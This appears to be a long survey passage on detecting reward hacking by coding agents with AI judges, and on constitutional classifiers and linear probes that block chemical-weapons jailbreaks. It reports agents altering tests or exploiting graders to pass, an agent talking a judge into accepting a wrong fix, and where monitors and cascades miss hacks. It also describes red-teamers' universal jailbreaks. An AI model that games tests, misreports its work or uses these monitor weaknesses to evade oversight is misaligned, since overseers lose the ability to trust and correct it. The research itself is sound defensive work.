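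An agent that passes an impossible task has broken an instruction, but it has not necessarily defeated the task. Some agents changed the faulty test back to match the description and left a working program. Gabor and colleagues, whose benchmark appears below, call this arguably desirable. In the table's terms, it is closer to a technical breach, and a judge that follows the rule's purpose might reasonably accept it.

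Zhong and colleagues also used the passing sessions to test judges. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The agent's program passed the test by doing the opposite of what the task required, and Opus 4 accepted the agent's explanation that this was "backward compatibility".

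### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three ways of catching hacks on 154 contest problems, most of which an agent can solve honestly. The agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a test script and most of the test cases. The first method tests the finished program on cases the researchers held back, which make up 30% of the total, up to ten per problem. The second checks whether the agent changed the test files. The third uses a judge that reads the problem and the finished program, and classifies the program as a hack, a legitimate attempt or a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all.

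On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes in judging submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one. Every judge made mistakes on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or contain an error. Gabor and colleagues consider most of GPT-5's mistakes on these problems debatable.

This evidence is thin because the 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed hacks, four of them on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses 30% of hacks would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. The researchers also read mainly the submissions that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked a hack that every method missed.

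Hidden tests were less precise. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual input. Three other heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed all the visible and hidden tests because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

Better hidden tests can help. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check each feature separately, while its hidden tests combine features as a real user would. In May 2026, every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones and were larger for smaller models.

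Checking for changed files mostly flagged harmless tidying. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script a few times, always after its program had passed. It once rewrote the script before a final run, which Gabor and colleagues counted as a hack even though the submitted program was correct.

### How Deshpande and colleagues built TRACE

TRACE, published in January 2026, covers subtler hacks than tampering with tests. Deshpande and colleagues defined 54 kinds in ten categories, including needlessly slow algorithms and comments that pad the code. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent sessions between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages. For hacked sessions, they named the hack in the prompt and asked for it to emerge gradually in a realistic project, without the user suggesting it. For clean sessions, the model wrote about similar work done properly.

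Three software engineers then judged whether each session was realistic, whether it contained a hack and, if so, what kind. They accepted about 81% of the sessions, which left 268 with hacks and 249 without. Their agreement on whether a hack was present had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the detection rate measures

GPT-5.2 had the best detection rate on TRACE, with 45% when it judged sessions alone and 63% when it compared several. The paper's introduction describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but its definition of the detection rate is a macro F1 score. For one class of session, F1 is

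F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's labels for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that the judge finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean sessions.

As with accuracy, very different judges can get the same score. The table shows what some imaginary judges would score on TRACE's 268 hacked and 249 clean sessions:

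| Hacks caught | Clean sessions wrongly flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 34% |
| 12% | 0% | 45% |
| 80% | 81% | 45% |
| 50% (coin toss) | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 0% | 63% |

A score of 45% is therefore worse than guessing, but it could belong to a cautious judge whose few flags are all correct. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a clean session when judging alone, but it missed most of the hacks. A developer choosing a judge needs the first two columns.

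### Judging alone and judging by comparison

Deshpande and colleagues showed judges one, five or ten sessions at a time. They grouped sessions because a common training method has a model attempt the same task several times, and a judge could compare those attempts. Larger groups helped all the models, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points going from one session to ten. Each TRACE session has its own scenario, so comparing attempts at a single task might help even more.

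Judges were also better at identifying the hack when most of the group was clean. That could be a problem in training, because once a model has learned a loophole, most of its attempts may use it, leaving the judge few clean ones for comparison.

Part of the improvement may come from the prompt. The published prompt describes the input as multiple sessions and instructs the judge to compare them to find outliers. If the researchers also used this prompt for single sessions, the lack of anything to compare could have made the judge less likely to flag them.

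### Hacks in the syntax and hacks in the meaning

Deshpande and colleagues call a hack syntactic if it tampers with the evaluation itself, for example by changing a test, and semantic if it meets the requirements but defeats their purpose. A judge has to understand the task to recognise a semantic hack. The distinction is close to the one between catching a suspicious pattern and catching a loophole.

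The models' match rates were roughly 0.6 to 0.95 on syntactic categories and 0 to 0.4 on semantic ones. A match rate measures how often a judge that flagged a session also described the right kind of hack. A judge can score low because it flagged sessions for other reasons, so the gap doesn't show how many semantic hacks the judges missed altogether.

Some of the semantic categories are also debatable. TRACE counts excessive comments and hints taken from the task description as hacks, though many programmers would not. Across repeated runs, the same model's verdicts agreed 70% of the time on style hacks and 100% of the time on code aimed at particular test cases.

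Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds of hack. But the comparison favours people, because TRACE includes only sessions that human reviewers accepted, and the reviewers rejected more sessions in the subjective categories.

The researchers read 34 sessions per model to see why judges succeeded or failed. Successful judges often quoted the relevant code and compared it with what an honest solution would have done. Judges that missed a hack often relied on the fact that the user had accepted the work, or that the agent had openly admitted its solution was inefficient. Others dismissed the hack as ordinary bad engineering. A judge of written outputs could make the same mistakes.

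### Why the judges did better on EvilGenie

EvilGenie's judges read one short program at a time and looked for blatant hacks that their prompt described in detail. TRACE's judges read long sessions that Claude had written to make the hacks hard to detect, and their prompt gave only a few examples of hacks. The two papers also report different measures, so a count of one or two mistakes can't be compared with a macro F1 of 45%.

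ImpossibleBench is the best evidence that the type of task matters, because the same judges with the same prompt caught far more cheating on contest problems from LiveCodeBench than on SWE-bench. EvilGenie's problems also come from LiveCodeBench, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that contest programs are much easier to judge than large projects. An LLM judge that is reliable on short programs with clear goals can still be unreliable on long sessions.

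A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's session and the official result, but not how the grader had reached that result. In September 2026, about 36% of the model's verdicts over 40 sessions were correct. By majority vote across three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean sessions. Whether an action is a hack often depends on whether it affected the grade, and the session alone may not show this.

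### Results from 2026 models

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven datasets of reward hacking and tested cheap, fairly recent models on six of them. One was TRACE and another was MALT, a set of long agent sessions that people had reviewed. The judges saw one session at a time and gave a probability that it was a hack. This table gives their accuracy as of October 2026:

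| Judge | MALT and TRACE | The other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 74% |

The first four judges were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the long sessions, mainly because they missed more hacks. GPT-5 Nano is an exception because it wrongly flagged 35% of clean outputs overall. Still, these small models scored well above chance on sessions judged alone, which is further reason to suspect that the prompt lowered TRACE's original scores. The pooled figures don't prove this, because MALT may have been easier than TRACE.

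A judge can also react to a suspicious context instead of the agent's conduct. In a June 2026 test from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, GPT-5.4 caught 71% of hacks in terminal sessions at a false-flag rate of 5%. The test left out sessions where someone had told the agent to hack and it had refused. GPT-5.4 gave these sessions a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary clean sessions. The researchers reasoned that the judge was right to react to the context, but flagging these sessions would be a mistake for a judge that rules on what the agent did.

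Other researchers use judges to measure how often newer agents hack. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and in August two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, flagged an average of 57% of runs as reward hacking. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues used several judges to review 3,810 passes on five agent benchmarks. The September results for SWEBench Pro show violations in 73% of the tasks considered for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Many earlier violations involved finding the official solution in the project's version history. The researchers didn't check that every model had the same access to that history, so the newer models may have had less opportunity to find solutions there.

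Luo and colleagues separate two questions, as the *Halifax* test does. A pass is "unearned" if the work doesn't show the ability that the task is meant to test. An unearned pass is a violation only if the session also shows a specific trick, deliberate use of it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven requested tests and they ran correctly, but the agent put them in a new file instead of the one the rubric named. That looks like a technical breach, so "unearned" covers more than loopholes.

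As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 sessions and agreed on 31. The judges matched them on all 31. This is encouraging for clear cases, but it leaves out the eight harder sessions, where the researchers disagreed.

### What carries over to written policies

A policy for prose has no test suite, but Zhong and colleagues' method can still work. For the citation rule, a developer could request a summary of five facts, three of which aren't in the supplied documents, and tell the model to report any fact it can't source. If the summary states all five with citations, the developer knows without reading it that three of the citations don't support their claims. The model also devises the loophole itself. The method won't produce technical breaches, so people still have to write those.

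For summaries, the developer can use a rougher equivalent of hidden tests: take a sample that the judge passed, pick a few claims at random from each, and see whether readers can confirm them from the cited pages. This tests the rule's purpose directly, and the model can't prepare for particular claims because the choice is random. The check is too slow for every output, but it can reveal a loophole that nobody thought to cover in the policy.

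The judge also needs the evidence that shows whether the output met the rule's purpose. For the citation rule, that means the documents as well as the summary, because the summary alone won't show that document 4 is a table of contents. The policy can add that a user's approval or the writer's explanation doesn't excuse a failure. Removing such explanations is riskier. When Quan and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the sessions, a small Qwen model got better at separating hacks from clean work, but the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash got worse.

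Comparing responses suits training and benchmarks, where a judge can have many responses to the same request. A filter usually has only one output to judge, so its developer should test it on single outputs.

A judge's good results on code are still weak evidence that it will do well on prose. Whether a program works is usually more clear-cut than whether a summary is fair, and judges can learn patterns specific to a dataset instead of the general idea. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on free-form outputs, mostly code and agent sessions, and it became almost perfect at ranking new examples from the same datasets. The same training made it worse than chance on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking.

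## Constitutional classifiers and what they learn from a written policy

A policy's author can label a few hundred outputs by hand, but a dependable classifier may need tens of thousands of examples. Anthropic has a language model write most of these examples from the policy, then uses them to train classifiers. Each classifier is a judge specialised in one kind of verdict, such as whether a conversation contains information about chemical weapons.

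Judging outputs by written principles goes back to Constitutional AI, a training method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. A model drafts a response, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the researchers train the model on the rewritten versions. The model then picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices supply the reward for further training. People write the principles, which are together called the constitution, and a model makes the individual judgments about harm.

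### From categories to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a constitution to build filters against information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their constitution is a list of harmful and harmless content categories. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The researchers turned the list into a filter in six steps:

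1. They wrote the categories. In the published version, the harmful ones cover obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents, and getting around the controls on them.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless responses. Another model removed any refusals, which would have blurred the difference between the two groups.
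3. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. Each example kept its label.
4. They added ordinary harmless requests from contractors to reduce false flags.
5. They trained one classifier to judge the user's prompt and another to judge the response.
6. They chose a threshold for each classifier, which is the score at which the system blocks the conversation.

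The response classifier has to work while the guarded model is still writing, so it gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word). But each training example has only one label, for the whole text. The researchers trained the classifier to minimise

loss = λ × (error in predicting the text) + Σₜ (error of the score at token t, compared with the label)

The first term, weighted by λ, helps the model keep its general language ability. During training, the researchers gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score up to that token. This matches how the filter works, because the system can't undo a decision to stop a response.

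The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false flags. On longer conversations from WildChat, for example, the filter could raise the refusal rate for harmless conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Classifiers built on a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, also learned the policy better than those built on the finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because assistant training already gives a model a standard of harm, which can differ from the policy's. The assistant may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for instance, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. Developers who build a judge from a finished assistant may have the same problem with their own policies.

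### What the harmless categories do

The harmless categories fall into three groups: harmless chemistry, such as how soap works; harms that don't involve chemistry, such as making a fake ID; and harmless requests on other subjects, such as writing a film review. Removing any group made the classifiers worse. Training with all of these categories improved attack detection by over 40% compared with training without them, even though both versions included the contractors' harmless requests.

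Training a classifier on harmless examples helps it catch harmful content because it allows a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier gives questions about soap a score of 0.7 and requests for weapons scores from 0.6 to 0.9. The threshold has to be above 0.7 to avoid blocking the soap questions, so the classifier misses every weapons request that scores below the threshold. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the soap questions' score to 0.2, the threshold can drop to 0.5 and the classifier catches all the weapons requests.

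The classifier also learns from the categories where the rule stops. A fake ID is harmful, but this filter isn't meant to stop it. The harmless list includes "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", so mentioning chemical weapons isn't enough to violate the rule. Some entries reuse words from the harmful categories in unrelated senses, such as "developing release systems for a computer program" and "increasing concentration when working". These entries are probably there to keep the classifier from reacting to the words alone. Contrast pairs do this more systematically.

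Examples near the boundary are useful only if their labels are right. For the later version of the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues left out examples from an automated attack generator because many of its supposedly harmless requests were too close to the harmful categories. They also describe correcting false flags by finding the subjects that the classifier wrongly blocks, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

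A written policy is harder to apply to specialist subjects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. A written boundary is therefore of limited use to a judge that lacks the subject knowledge to apply it.

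### Tests of the first classifiers

Anthropic tested an early prototype by red-teaming, or inviting people to try to break it. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

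But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. The red-teaming test didn't count these refusals, so even a filter that refused everything would have passed it.

The results for refusals and cost come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model. In automated tests with 10,000 generated attacks, the guarded model blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

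Anthropic then opened a system guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one question, four received answers to all eight, and one of these four had found a universal jailbreak. That took about 3,700 hours of collective effort, so the classifiers made attacks much harder but not impossible.

The prototype's test also depended on an AI judge, and participants found a loophole in the grading that made the filter look weaker than it was. The judge compared each answer with a rubric of expected details, and long answers could earn points for tangential technical material. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those from an unguarded model.

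### Judging the response together with the prompt

The first system judged prompts and responses separately, but some responses are harmful only in light of the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt, then keeps checking the response together with the prompt as the model writes.

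Judges often need context to catch loophole cases too. The answer about the wrong subject contained no false claims, so a judge could find the problem only by comparing it with the question. For a summary, the judge also needs the documents it cites.

The experimental evidence that exchange classifiers are more robust is weaker than this argument. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each scoring at least half as high on a rubric as an unguarded model's answer. Participants found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate.

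With so few failures, chance could easily produce this difference. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so if both systems were equally robust, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 failures. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

A split at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in four. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but one skilled participant might find several.

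The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this difference to matter much, because the earlier work found that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

Two later systems that also judge the whole exchange had six serious failures in 767,000 queries. Including them, systems that judge the whole exchange had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for those that don't. Chance would produce a result this favourable about one time in 22. This is better evidence, but the later tests used some different questions, different rewards and newer classifiers. A cleaner experiment would give the same participants the same questions and the same guarded model, and vary only whether the classifier can read the prompt and response together.

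### A cascade to reduce the cost

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The idea predates language models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2001 system for recognising objects in images that rejected most of the negative examples with a first layer that needed little compute.

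The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of exchanges that the first one passes on. In the first version of the cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the accurate classifier on everything. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. More than half of that gain came from the updated second classifier, which by itself would have cut the cost threefold.

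The first classifier can raise many false flags without much harm, because a flag only leads to a closer look. But the second classifier can't catch anything the first one doesn't pass on. Suppose the first classifier passes on 60% of loophole cases and the second catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches only 57%, which testing the second classifier alone would not reveal. The first classifier is especially likely to miss loophole cases, since they often look acceptable on a quick reading. A developer should therefore measure how many of them each stage misses.

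### How the linear probe works

The final system uses an even cheaper first check, called a linear probe. As a language model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. These would normally be discarded after use. The probe combines them into a score:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, w holds a learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The second formula converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate language model with 4 billion parameters.

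A single unusual token can produce a misleadingly high score, so in training the probe uses the average of the last 16 scores. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high score alone would imply a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −3.25, which implies about 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

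The researchers also had to deal with the fact that each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% for that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position t a weight in the training loss equal to

e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. Positions with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless until something harmful appears. If the probe gives a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, that position gets most of the weight and training corrects it. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

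On a set of about 7,000 attempted attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If it passes one on to the classifier, the system decides based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

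### Results for the final system

This table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the earlier pair of separate classifiers.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
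| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious failure but no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The 87% drop in refusal rate reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first is the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations for the 2025 chemical weapons filter, and the second is the share of queries flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. All of these rates include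 any dangerous requests the filters were right to block, so they aren't false-positive rates.

The final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the earlier pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for people in one field. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because of false flags. Anthropic still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or do harm. Developers should therefore report false flags separately for users whose work is closest to the rule's boundary.

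### Harms that the categories leave out

The tests of these classifiers covered disguised violations much more thoroughly than loopholes. The automated attacks in 2025 included methods absent from the classifiers' training, but all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. Anyone who understood what such an exchange was about could match it to a category in the constitution. The results are good evidence that the classifiers can recognise a listed harm in an unfamiliar form, but the attacks didn't test harms that the constitution leaves out.

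Suppose a developer uses the same method for the rule on citations in research summaries. The harmful categories might be missing citations, citations to pages that don't support the claim, and long documents cited without page numbers. The harmless ones might include sentences that state no facts and pairs of sentences that share a citation. A model could then generate thousands of summaries in each category. But the rewritten citation rule still allows a summary made up of vague claims, and such a summary doesn't clearly belong to any harmful category. The classifier might pass it because it resembles the harmless sentences that state no facts, and generating more examples from the same categories wouldn't help.

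The prompt classifier receives a short statement of what the filter is for. Its instructions are to decide whether a conversation contains information that "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons", which is closer to a purpose than the list of categories is. This could help it recognise a harm that nobody listed. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers with such instructions did better than classifiers that only output a score, and suggested that the task description might be one reason. But they didn't test whether the instructions helped with harms outside the categories.

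The instructions also require the classifier to flag anything it can't understand at all. This rule deliberately covers some harmless text, because the developer would rather accept a few false flags than rely on the classifier to guess what unreadable text contains.

The probe learned from the written policy less directly than the other classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores from another constitutional classifier, which had learned from examples that a model generated from the categories. If the categories leave out a harm, nothing in this process adds it.

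Monitoring real use with a judge that doesn't depend on the same list can reveal omissions. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should review it. Since June 2026, this method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and the company has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

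On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false flags. These figures measure agreement with another AI judge, so they can't show how many harms both judges missed. The misuse that other methods had overlooked is more relevant evidence here.

### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

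OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input, so a developer can close a known gap by editing the policy instead of generating new examples and retraining the model. OpenAI first developed the approach for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that checks its generated images and videos. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching human experts' verdicts. The model still learned from labelled examples, but the aim was to teach it how to apply policies in general rather than one in particular.

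In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two gpt-oss-safeguard models received several policies at once and had to give the correct verdict under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The measure is strict because one wrong verdict fails the whole input. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a judge would need to be right about 86% of the time on each to score 46%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy on each one.

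OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with written instructions, even when Sonnet could reason first or had 32 examples. The classifiers also cost less to run. But Sonnet's instructions were only about a page long and didn't include the constitution's categories, so the comparison doesn't show how well Sonnet could have applied the full policy.

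Reading a policy for every verdict also takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Filtering by subject may be a safer first step for catching loopholes than filtering for suspicious content, because an output that exploits a loophole is usually still about the rule's subject even when nothing in it looks wrong.

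A judge may not use the policy it is given. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested judges on content that violated a rule, after deleting that rule from the policy and keeping the others, so that the correct verdict changed from a violation to a pass. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned to recognise content that is usually forbidden, regardless of the policy it was given. Rearranging the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

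Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been reasonable, because another rule in the policy with a related purpose could still cover the content if read broadly. But all the models judged the same cases, so overlap between rules can't easily explain why one model changed its verdict more than twice as often as another.

A developer could adapt this test to find out whether a judge uses a rule's stated purpose. The developer would change only the purpose and keep the wording and the output the same. For example, a visitor with filthy bare feet defeats the purpose of a ban on shoes if the ban is meant to keep the floor clean, but not if it is meant to reduce noise. A judge that gives the same verdict both times is either applying only the wording or assuming a purpose of its own.

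*ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that writes a rationale before its verdict, because a label alone doesn't show whether the judge applied the policy correctly. Judges that write out their reasoning still need to be tested for this. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include statements that don't reflect the policy it was given.

Run-time classifiers also depend on the quality of the written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection or overly broad filtering.

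A developer could combine the two approaches by having a run-time judge label summaries according to the citation rule and its stated purpose, then using those labels to train a classifier that needs less compute for everyday use. The policy's author should check the labels on loophole cases first, since the classifier would also learn the judge's mistakes.

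## Training a judge on paired cases and on the reasons for rules

Few outputs in ordinary traffic exploit a loophole, so a judge can learn little about loopholes from it. A developer can instead write loophole cases and pair each with an almost identical case that deserves the opposite verdict. The procedure below is a proposal that combines findings from separate studies. Researchers have tested some of its steps on related problems, but no published study appears to have trained a judge using the whole procedure.

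1. Collect rules and state the purpose of each in a sentence or two.
2. For each rule, write outputs for all four combinations of wording and purpose, as in the stories about dogs and shoes.
3. Arrange the outputs in contrast pairs, which are nearly identical cases that differ only in the feature that should change the verdict.
4. Have people label the wording and the purpose separately.
5. Train the judge to give a verdict on the wording, a verdict on the purpose with a short reason, and then a decision.
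6. Keep some rules out of training altogether, and test the judge on those.

### One rule worked through

Suppose a phone company's assistant has to follow the rule "A reply that recommends a plan must state the plan's price". The company wants customers to know what they will pay before they choose. The table shows four replies that recommend the same plan. The last column gives the verdicts if the company instead wanted each reply, read by itself, to record the price in case of a dispute.

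| Reply | Wording | Purpose: customers know what they will pay | Purpose: the reply records the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the price as £35 a month | Met | Served | Served |
| Gives the price as £0.0000135 a second | Met | Defeated | Served |
| Gives no price, but the customer has just mentioned the £35 | Broken | Served | Defeated |
| Gives no price, and the customer hasn't mentioned one | Broken | Defeated | Defeated |

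Under the company's actual purpose, the two replies that state a price are a contrast pair because they differ only in the unit. The two replies without a price are also a contrast pair. Their text is identical and only the customer's message differs, so the judge has to see the whole conversation.

Scoring a judge on whole pairs gives it no credit for reading only the rule's wording, passing everything or flagging everything. Each of these habits produces the same decision on both members of a pair, so the judge always gets one of the two cases wrong. A judge that tosses a coin for each case gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

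A judge could still learn a shortcut, such as flagging any price in an odd unit. To prevent this, the developer can also train it on the same replies under the other purpose, as in the earlier test with the ban on shoes. Under that purpose, the price per second passes, because anyone handling a dispute can convert it to about £35 for a 30-day month, and the reply that relied on the customer's message fails.

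Two groups of people label the replies. One group sees the rule without its purpose and says whether the reply states the plan's price. The other sees the purpose without the rule and says whether the customer would know what they will pay. If one group were asked only whether the reply broke the rule, its answers would mix the two judgments, as answers did in the studies of dogs and shoes. The policy's owner settles disagreements or marks the case as one the judge should send to a person.

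The judge then learns to produce an answer like this for the price per second:

> Wording: met. Purpose: defeated, because few customers can turn a price per second into a monthly bill. Decision: violation.

The decision follows the rule's purpose because this policy puts purpose above wording. A company could use the same judge with a policy that does the opposite.

For 200 rules with three situations each, the numbers are:

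| Item | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 rules × 4 combinations × 3 situations | 2,400 |
| Contrast pairs under the original purposes | 200 × 2 × 3 | 1,200 |
| Training and test cases, with a second purpose for each rule | 2,400 × 2 | 4,800 |
| Questions for labellers | 2,400 on wording + 4,800 on purpose | 7,200 |
| Answers, with three people per question | 7,200 × 3 | 21,600 |

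At a minute per answer, the labelling takes 360 hours. If the developer trains on 160 rules and holds out 40, the judge learns from 3,840 cases and is tested on the other 960, of which 120 are loophole cases under the original purposes. A judge that catches 90 of those 120 scores 75%, with a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points if the cases are independent. If the judge always gets all three loophole cases for a rule right or all three wrong, the margin is about 13 points. Adding rules is therefore more useful than adding situations for existing rules. Closely related rules, such as one on prices and one on fees, should go together in either the training set or the test set, or the test will partly measure what the judge remembers.

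### How much of this researchers have tested

The tested method most similar to swapping purposes comes from content moderation. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on identical posts that had opposite labels under different policies. They started with a moderate policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech and drug sales, and wrote four stricter or looser versions of each. In some areas they also made small changes to every version, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these labels wrong. The method targets the fault researchers found in DynaGuard, which kept most of its verdicts after they deleted a rule.

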